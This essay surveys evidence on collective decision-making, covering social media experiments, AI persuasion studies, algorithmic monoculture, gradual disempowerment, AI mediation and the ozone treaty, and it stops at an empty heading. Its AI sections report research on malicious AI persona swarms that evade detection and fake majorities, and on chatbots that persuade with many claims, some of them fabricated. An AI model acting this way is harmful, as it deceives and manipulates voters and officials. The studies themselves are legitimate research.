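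The biologist Carl Bergstrom, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, told Sanders in *Crisis Discipline* that he knows of no "invisible hand" that would restore good information after a disturbance. Hayek's argument about prices is one reason to think there might not be one. A trader who acts on false information about tin usually loses money, but someone who shares a false story online may lose nothing and gain followers.

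### Study first, or act at once?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that the study of collective behaviour should become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, in which scientists advise on a system before they fully understand it. They also propose a Hippocratic oath for people who study or alter collective behaviour, though Bergstrom told Sanders he was not very keen on the oath. He preferred careful regulation, more transparency, and more control for users over what they see.

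Cheong and Jones (2021), in *Swarm intelligence begins now or never*, agree about the danger but object to the remedy. They think a vast international coalition of experts would be another case of the excessive scale that caused the problem. They compare it to founding a weather bureau while a huge hurricane is already reaching land, a comparison reprinted in MindBlog's *A debate over stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021). They want people to reduce the scale of their networks locally and immediately, and scientists to start warning the public through every channel they have.

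Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, ask what reducing scale would involve and whether any society has done it voluntarily. They add that sudden changes to a complex system are a classic cause of cascades. They doubt that more forceful warnings would work, since scientists were unusually united about Covid-19 and still failed to persuade many politicians and citizens.

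The reply is convincing about hasty restructuring, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. A crisis discipline needs data, and Bergstrom compared researchers' position to fighting climate change when ExxonMobil owns all the thermometers. Both sides also assume there is a crisis. Bergstrom told Sanders that societies had lost the ability to handle some events they could have handled more smoothly 20 or 30 years earlier. But the MMR scare is a counterexample from that period, and more than half the world's population had taken a Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, about a year after the first approvals.

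### What studies of social media have found

The broadest summary of the evidence is a 2023 review in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues of 496 studies of digital media and politics from around the world. They linked digital media use to more political participation and greater exposure to news, especially in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, and only about two dozen used methods that could support causal conclusions.

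Sergei Guriev and colleagues studied the spread of 3G mobile internet across 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. When 3G reached a region, approval of the government tended to fall, but only where the internet was uncensored. People with 3G also became more aware of corruption after real scandals. Lower trust can therefore mean that citizens are better informed, so not every fall in trust should be counted as damage.

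Experiments can separate cause from correlation more directly. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside researchers work with its staff on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Two later experiments took place on X, formerly Twitter.

| What changed | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of an algorithm's choice | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation |
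| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change on eight measures |
| Account switched off | About 20,000 on Facebook, 16,000 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Polarisation effects close to zero |
| Hostile political posts moved up or down on X | About 1,250 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale |
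| X's algorithm switched on or off | Nearly 5,000 | 7 weeks | Shift towards conservative positions when switched on, none when switched off |

The Meta trials changed what people saw. In the like-minded-sources trial, the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with similar politics fell by about a third. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also contained fewer uncivil posts. People who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news. Those who gave up Facebook were less politically active, mainly online, but voted at about the same rate. They may also have supported Donald Trump slightly less, but this result fell short of the researchers' standard for significance.

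Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran the trial on hostile posts without help from X, as they describe in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of 35 posts before it appeared. Software picked out the political posts, rated them for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and moved the most hostile ones up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The trial lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether the effect lasts or grows.

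In the other X trial, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran in 2023, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on some issues, such as the investigations into Trump. Switching from the algorithm to a chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party.

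### Why effects on individuals don't settle the question

Most of these trials measured what individuals think or feel, but the worry about collective control is about what groups do. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can't predict a collective effect by simply adding up individual ones. Several of them also wrote the 2021 paper or the 2023 review, so they are not neutral, but their point is correct.

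A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how large the difference can be. His example was a riot, but a bank run works the same way. Suppose a bank has 100 customers. The first will withdraw her money on hearing a rumour, the second if one other person has done so, the third if two have, and so on. The first withdrawal sets off the second, then the third, until all 100 customers have taken out their money. Now suppose another bank has the same customers, except that the second waits for two withdrawals. The first customer still withdraws her money, but nobody follows her. The average number of withdrawals that customers wait for is 49.5 at the first bank and 49.51 at the other, a difference no survey would detect, yet only the first bank fails. Conversely, if the 50 calmest customers of the other bank each needed 10 fewer withdrawals to act, the average would fall by 5 and there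 would still be no run.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give several reasons why trials may miss real effects. One is that people influence each other. On election day in 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a message with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through its influence on friends. A study that counted only direct effects would have found less than a fifth of the total. In the Meta trials, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and reshared, so the algorithm still affected their feeds.

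Another reason is that removing a cause may not undo its effects. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would hardly get worse at the language, but this wouldn't prove the app had taught them nothing. The trial of X's algorithm fits this pattern. The Meta trials might too, since researchers can't observe today's adults as they would be if Facebook had never existed. The timing may also have mattered, because Meta had temporarily changed its normal feed around the 2020 election to show less news from untrustworthy sources.

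Small effects are also hard to detect. The 60,000 direct votes were about one for every thousand people who saw the message, or 0.1 percentage points. A trial comparing two groups of 10,000 people, with turnout of around 70%, has a standard error of about 0.65 points and would almost certainly miss an effect this small. But such an effect could decide a close election if it helped one side more than the other. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points.

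Even with these problems, a result of "no detectable effect" is not evidence of harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of the problems to make trials understate effects, but they accept that trials can also overstate them and think trials of interventions against misinformation probably do. People can still use trials of individual feeds to answer personal questions, such as whether to take a break from social media.

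Researchers can study groups more directly by assigning whole networks, schools or towns to one version of a platform, so that friends receive the same treatment. They can also use natural variation between groups, as Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues did for the Russian protests of 2011. The social network VK had spread first, for reasons unrelated to politics, to the home towns of students who had been at university with its founder. Cities with 10% more users had 19% more protesters. VK also increased support for the government, so the researchers concluded that it had increased protest mainly by making coordination easier, rather than by spreading criticism. The protesters still did not get the new elections they demanded.

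Organising a protest is also easier than reaching a joint decision, because protesters need to agree only on a time, a place and something they oppose, while a parliament or a city has to agree on what to do instead. Few studies measure whether social media affect, for example, how long parliaments take to pass budgets or how often governments abandon agreed plans.

### The case that the threat is overstated

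Sceptics argue that outright falsehoods reach too few people to have made collective decisions much harder. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15% of what Americans watched and read each day, and that Americans got about five times as much news from television as from the internet. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of a large sample of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Ceren Budak and colleagues concluded in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that exposure is mostly concentrated among a small fringe who already want such content. People may share false stories because they already distrust institutions, and the stories may do little to cause that distrust.

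Comparisons between countries support this view. By the end of 2021, more than eight in ten people in Portugal were fully vaccinated against Covid-19, compared with fewer than a third in Bulgaria. Facebook was popular in both countries, so trust in doctors and government, and how well officials ran the campaign, must explain much of the difference.

The sceptics have a strong case that social media have not fooled the average citizen. But social media may still make some collective decisions harder, because a fringe can matter a great deal in a bank run or a riot, or when 95% of people need to take a vaccine. Counting only outright falsehoods may also leave out the most influential material. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much posts on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to take a Covid-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false had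 little effect because few people saw them. Unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines had about 46 times the effect. One was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, which was accurate but misleading about the risk. Nearly 55 million people saw it on Facebook, and removing false posts would not have affected it.

The platforms' influence on researchers is another reason for caution. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers made such a link visible. Industry ties were more common than average in papers on why people share misinformation and less common in papers on how platforms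 work. This could lead the field to focus more on users' mistakes than on platform design.

The study, a preprint, doesn't show that papers with industry ties reached wrong conclusions. Its definition of a tie is broad, and researchers who want good data often have to work with the companies that hold it. Two of its four authors also wrote the 2021 paper on the crisis, so they have their own position in the dispute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms testing their own products have long assigned whole clusters of connected users to different versions. The Meta trials instead assigned people one by one.

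## Does AI weaken or strengthen collective decision-making?

The algorithms in the Meta and X trials mostly chose among posts that people had written. Newer AI systems can write the posts, argue with anyone who replies, and do some of the work that a decision depends on. They could weaken collective decisions by persuading people on a large scale, letting human skills decay, making everyone's judgements alike, or making people's participation unnecessary. They could also help people agree and notice problems sooner.

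### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system, without knowing which, typically for about 14 minutes. Afterwards, they rated the position again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

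| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. 43 of them were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about 4 points.

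The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It answered with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

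This is a bad sign for public debate, because it gives an advantage to whoever can produce the most claims, true or not. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

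The participants were also paid to stay and chat. If a campaign could get 1% of voters to sit through such a conversation, the country's average opinion would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. The effect could be larger if people talk to the same chatbot every day, which these experiments didn't test.

Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months. In 2026 they reported that chatbots can also talk people into such beliefs. Whether a chatbot corrects or spreads false beliefs therefore depends largely on who gives it instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

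### Crowds of invented people

AI can also influence people by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could vary its style, join a community months before an election, and test thousands of messages to see which ones work.

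Suppose 20 people discuss a proposal online and split evenly. If 20 invented neighbours join and all support it, a visitor sees 75% support. A council that reads the discussion to learn what residents want is misled, and residents who judge a claim by how many others believe it may change their minds.

Schroeder and colleagues say such harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. The evidence so far supports only part of this account.

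| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Political groups use AI-made videos and personas | Observed |
| Networks of fake accounts take part in election debates | Observed, though people run some of the accounts |
| One operator runs thousands of personas that coordinate and adapt by themselves | Projected |
| Invented majorities change election results | Projected |

The 2026 American midterm elections provided several cases. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fraudulent videos about a Senate candidate, probably made with AI. Fifteen automated accounts spread the post immediately, and three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos about 12 hours later. It had roughly 857,000 views within a day. The operation still relied on influencers, some of them paid, who had real audiences.

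The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that the *New York Times* found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated political personalities. Each post probably cost $1 to $3 to make. TikTok said the accounts were spammers seeking attention and that it saw no sign of a covert influence campaign.

Fake accounts can also post a lot without reaching many people. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports a study by the monitoring company Cyabra, which estimated that about one in nine posts on six races came from fake accounts. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, and the researchers had no evidence that the fake accounts changed any votes. Similarly, Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 campaign, with no detectable effect on opinions or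 turnout.

Human staff are expensive and slow, so AI could remove some of the limits on such campaigns. A later paper with the same lead author, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are operating at scale. It predicts that people and AI will run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility, and AI supplying translation and volume. It also warns that journalists and officials may mistake a fabricated online majority for national opinion, especially in countries where only a minority is online. A campaign could then affect decisions without persuading many citizens.

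### Do people lose skills they hand over?

People who let AI do a task may become worse at doing it themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with randomised trials. In the first, Americans solved 12 fraction problems, either with an AI assistant that had the answers or without help. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

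Uneven exclusions weaken this result. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If everyone removed had scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%, so the difference in exclusions could in principle explain the entire gap.

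Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second trial that excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was not statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%. The better evidence therefore supports a modest harm to performance, but the evidence that people give up more easily is mixed.

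How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use it, so the comparison isn't a fair test. But the result agrees with an experiment in Turkish high schools by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Ordinary access to a chatbot during maths practice lowered students' later exam scores, and a version designed to give hints largely avoided the drop.

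These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the tests followed immediately, so the results can't show how using AI for years affects professionals. A study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres comes closer. After the centres introduced AI to help find growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workloads may have contributed to the drop.

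Lost skill becomes a collective problem when people need to take over from a machine or judge whether it is right. Suppose a city's engineers let software balance the water pressure for ten years. The valves still work by hand, but if nobody remembers which ones to turn, the city only appears to have a manual backup. An outage at one AI supplier could expose the same weakness in many cities at once. A city can reduce this risk by having its engineers run the system by hand a few times a year, much as aircraft carrier crews rehearse for emergencies.

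### When everyone relies on the same algorithm

Even an accurate algorithm can make a group's decisions worse if everybody uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for firms competing to hire people.

Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 70% of the time and backwards the other 30%. Both firms can instead use the same algorithm, which ranks them correctly 80% of the time and backwards the other 20%. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other firm then takes the highest remaining candidate on its own list. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire.

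| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the algorithm** | 5.00 | 5.82 |
| **Use own recruiter** | 4.82 | 5.13 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and get 5.00. They would have got 5.13 if both had kept their less accurate recruiters, because when the algorithm is wrong, it is wrong for both firms. With the algorithm, both firms miss the best candidate 20% of the time. Two independent recruiters, each wrong 30% of the time, both miss her only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

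A much better algorithm avoids the trap. If it were right 90% of the time, the firms would get 5.50 each by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that is better than human recruiters, but not by enough to avoid the trap, can always create it. The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and another, with three firms, is a fall from 0.552 to 0.551. Under other assumptions, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

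AI models often make the same mistakes, so using several should help less than it would if their mistakes differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

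Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many people the models treated wrongly.

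Forecasting shows a similar pattern, although the size of the problem is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because two cautious forecasters who both say 50% will always be wrong by the same amount and in the same direction, even if they share no sources. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

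The financial experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) are more worrying for coordination between domains. In simulated markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than those of two weak models from the same company. When the models received misleading information, market prices strayed five to seven times as far from their correct values as they did with ordinary noise. Real markets have other traders and safeguards, so nobody knows whether the effect would be as large there.

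Similarity between AI models' choices can also be useful. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that, when nothing rewards agreement, AI models make much more similar choices than people do. This would help drivers who must all keep to the same side of the road, but not investors who need to spread their risks.

The strongest reason for doubt is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by one of the people who first described the problem. It concludes that monoculture is less serious than critics supposed and that none of the objections to it is decisive in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of hiring. Both papers concern decisions such as hiring, where a bad choice does one firm a little harm. The danger is greater where a society relies on different people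 making different mistakes, as when several agencies check whether a dam is safe. If they all consult similar models, their combined approval may give little more assurance than a single agency's.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces their participation, even without a hostile system or sudden breakthrough. According to the paper, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people, and much of the pressure to serve them would disappear if that need did.

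Firms need workers and customers. If AI can do a job better for less money, a firm that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. As wages become a smaller share of income, more spending comes from people who own AI systems, and production shifts toward what they want. This can happen without any manager wanting it, because each is responding to competition, like the towns that pump too much groundwater.

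People have so far written a culture's stories, chosen which to repeat, and argued about what is right, so an idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to spread less well. If AI systems write and recommend much of what people read, and keep them company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit the systems' owners.

The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives them power even when elections fail. A general strike is a powerful threat when people do 80% of a country's work, but a much weaker one when they do 10% and machines can carry on without them. A government that collects its taxes from a few AI companies and uses machines for policing has less reason to listen to its citizens.

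The argument is stronger because the three areas are linked. Today, voters can make the state regulate firms, and journalists can expose officials. But companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that favour them. A government that depends on their taxes, or fears falling behind a rival country, may then loosen the rules, which speeds up the replacement of workers. If people lose influence in all three areas at once, they can't use one to correct the others.

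Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments can raise revenue with few workers. Michael Ross found that oil wealth has helped authoritarian governments stay in power, particularly since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Governments that don't need their citizens' labour may therefore still serve them if strong institutions are in place first.

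One objection is that people would notice and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Millions of unemployed voters might demand limits on AI, and serious unrest could disrupt the power supplies and factories that AI needs. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but people might not act in time, because they have most of their bargaining power at the beginning, when the losses are small and the benefits are easy to see.

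Another objection is that people don't need to work to have influence. Few pensioners have jobs, yet they own shares, vote in large numbers and do well in many countries. However, they live in societies that still need workers, and many workers expect to retire or have retired parents. Pensioners' income also depends on a state that enforces their property rights. If AI made everyone dependent on such rights, people's income and influence would depend heavily on who owned the AI companies and whether those owners could change the law.

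A third objection is that AI systems that do what their users want would protect people's interests. Everyone could have an adviser to read contracts and watch the government. This would help people who now can't afford a lawyer, but it wouldn't resolve conflicts between users. In the groundwater example, a loyal adviser to either town would still recommend pumping heavily.

People could also become better off while losing influence relative to AI. Chin and colleagues note that the 2025 paper covers both relative and absolute disempowerment. A person whose vote matters less may still have better health care and more free time than her parents did. Only absolute disempowerment, where people can no longer secure what they need, would clearly be a catastrophe.

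The proposed mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Liu and colleagues present their trials as cognitive evidence, which claims too much, because worse results on a few fraction problems do not show that people are losing influence over a state. Better evidence would be that, in the countries that use the most AI, workers receive a falling share of national income and governments respond less to public opinion than they used to.

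### Can AI help groups agree?

AI can also work as a mediator. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a test of a system they called the "Habermas Machine", after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British people considered divisive questions about subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. Each person wrote down an opinion, and the system then took four steps:

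1. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view.
2. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
3. The system held a simulated vote with those rankings and showed the group the winner.
4. The members wrote criticisms, and the system repeated the process with these included.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points afterwards. The final statements also gave weight to minority criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority's view.

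The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so a skilled mediator might have done better. The members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check whether their claims were true. People can also agree on a statement because it is vague. Everyone may like the statement "The government should manage immigration fairly," for example, but it doesn't help them decide how many visas to issue.

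Later work has tried similar methods in more realistic settings. On X, users can add corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts, but the platform shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Many notes never qualify. In 2025 Soham De and colleagues used AI to combine existing notes into new ones designed to win broad support. Participants preferred the new notes to the best existing note about three times out of four.

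Also in 2025, officials in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part online, casting more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and AI tools sorted and summarised the results. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than 2,000 of the ideas. This gave officials a much fuller account of residents' wishes than a few public meetings could. But people chose whether to take part, and approving an idea for more doctors is easier than deciding which road repairs to postpone to pay for them.

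AI may also help people learn about an issue before they decide. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did. This suggests that voters who use chatbots need not be worse informed than those who search the internet, though it doesn't show that chatbots make voters much better informed.

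### Forecasting, monitoring and negotiation

Good forecasts give a society more time to act. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people either an advanced AI assistant or a simpler one for making forecasts. The advanced assistant improved accuracy by about a quarter, even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The researchers found no consistent sign that sharing an assistant made the group's average forecast less accurate, which is some reassurance for those concerned that shared assistants make people's forecasts too similar.

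People may still forecast better than AI alone. In Spiro's study, the combined forecasts of people on the website Metaculus were much more accurate than those of the best of three AI models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but the result shows why an official shouldn't replace a good group of forecasters just because a chatbot is cheaper.

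AI is more clearly useful for monitoring things people otherwise couldn't. Google researchers reported in 2024 that their AI system could predict river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could on the same day, including on rivers without gauges. Fernando Paolo and colleagues used AI to search satellite images for ships and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. Countries that share a fishery can't enforce a catch limit if they don't know who is fishing.

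Better monitoring can change people's incentives as well as their knowledge. In the groundwater example, a town gets 3 if both towns hold back and 4 if it alone pumps heavily. Suppose heavy pumping now carries a fine of 2, but only if inspectors detect it. With a 30% chance of detection, a town that pumps heavily alone gets 3.4 on average (4 − 0.3 × 2), so it still does better than by holding back. With a 60% chance, it gets 2.8 and does better by holding back. At 60%, holding back is also better if the other town pumps heavily, because it yields 0 while heavy pumping yields −0.2 on average. Satellites and AI can raise the chance of detection, but the towns still need someone with the authority to collect the fine.

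AI can also negotiate, which could help organisations that have too many small agreements to settle by hand. In a pilot by the retailer Walmart, a chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers it approached, many of which were too small to get much attention from a human buyer. But a skilled negotiator may just win a larger share of the value for its owner. In 2025, researchers at MIT reported on a competition with more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents reached deals more often but tended to get less of the value in each deal, while dominant agents got more. If every organisation therefore chooses a dominant agent, they may all end up with fewer deals.

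### From small groups to whole societies

AI mediation that works in small groups may fail with millions of people. Participants in the Habermas Machine study had time to read each other's views and were paid to do it, but most citizens have neither the time nor the pay, and those who volunteer may be unusually willing to compromise. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in 2025 that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, the result will leave out some of those whose agreement matters most.

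A society can divide a large discussion into many small ones. AI makes this easier because it can run thousands of groups at once and carry ideas between them. But if a single AI system mediates every group, its biases could tilt all their statements in the same direction, whereas the biases of many human mediators would partly cancel out. The public would therefore need some say in who chooses the system, and a way to test it for bias.

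Agreement is also only part of a collective decision. The large groups studied by Van Huyck and colleagues failed to coordinate even though everyone wanted the same result. A statement that everyone supports may give people a little more confidence, but a city still has to raise the money, assign the work and deal with anyone who breaks the agreement. AI is likely to help most where people lack information or can't process enough of it, and least where they already understand their conflict and nobody can enforce a settlement.

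Researchers could test this by randomly offering some towns AI mediation and others ordinary public meetings before each town decides how to save water. After a dry summer, they would need to check which towns had used less.

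## How have societies regained control, and what are the risks of trying?

An agreement is worth little unless people check whether it is working and correct it when it isn't. The protection of the ozone layer is the best global example of this.

### The ozone layer as a control loop

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up there and release chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years, but other uses kept growing.

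Scientists detected the loss of ozone almost too late. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s, with an instrument designed in the 1920s. In May 1985 three of its scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that spring ozone had fallen by more than a third in about ten years. A NASA satellite had recorded the loss too, but its software had marked such low readings as probable errors.

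Governments then agreed on limits before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed a protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987 to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research flights over Antarctica that month produced the strongest evidence until then that chlorine was responsible.

A country could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and sold cheap CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer. To discourage this, the protocol banned its members from buying CFCs, and later some products containing them, from countries outside it. Suppose staying out saves a country 2 but costs it 5 multiplied by the share of its trading partners that have joined. Joining is then better only once more than 40% of them have joined (5 × 0.4 = 2). The trade measures turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust, in which each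 country gains by joining if enough others do. The negotiators also made the protocol take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being one of a handful of early members.

Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused the damage. The protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

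The first limits, set in 1987, were so weak that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising for decades. But the members had agreed to review the science regularly, and a two-thirds majority could tighten the schedule for gases already on the list, even for members that voted against. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. In 2016 the members also agreed to cut the use of HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

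Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery takes this long because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

The monitoring also revealed cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The rise had gone unnoticed for about six years, partly because few stations could locate emissions in that part of the world.

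### Why climate change is harder

Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it saw that regulation would create a market for substitutes it could develop. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and whole countries depend on the income from selling them.

The United States also had a reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In the late 1980s, American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits even if no other country took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Few countries can expect a similar return from cutting carbon emissions on their own, because most of the benefit goes to others.

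Trade measures are harder to apply as well. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make, and the officer can't tell from the product whether that energy came from coal. In 2026 the European Union began applying its carbon price to imported steel, cement and a few other goods, which requires detailed records from foreign factories.

Some of these differences are shrinking. Solar panels and batteries have become so cheap that many buyers now choose them without a treaty. The ozone case suggests that an affordable substitute makes an agreement much easier to reach, and that firms have a reason to develop substitutes when they expect an agreement.

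### How managers caught up with the railways

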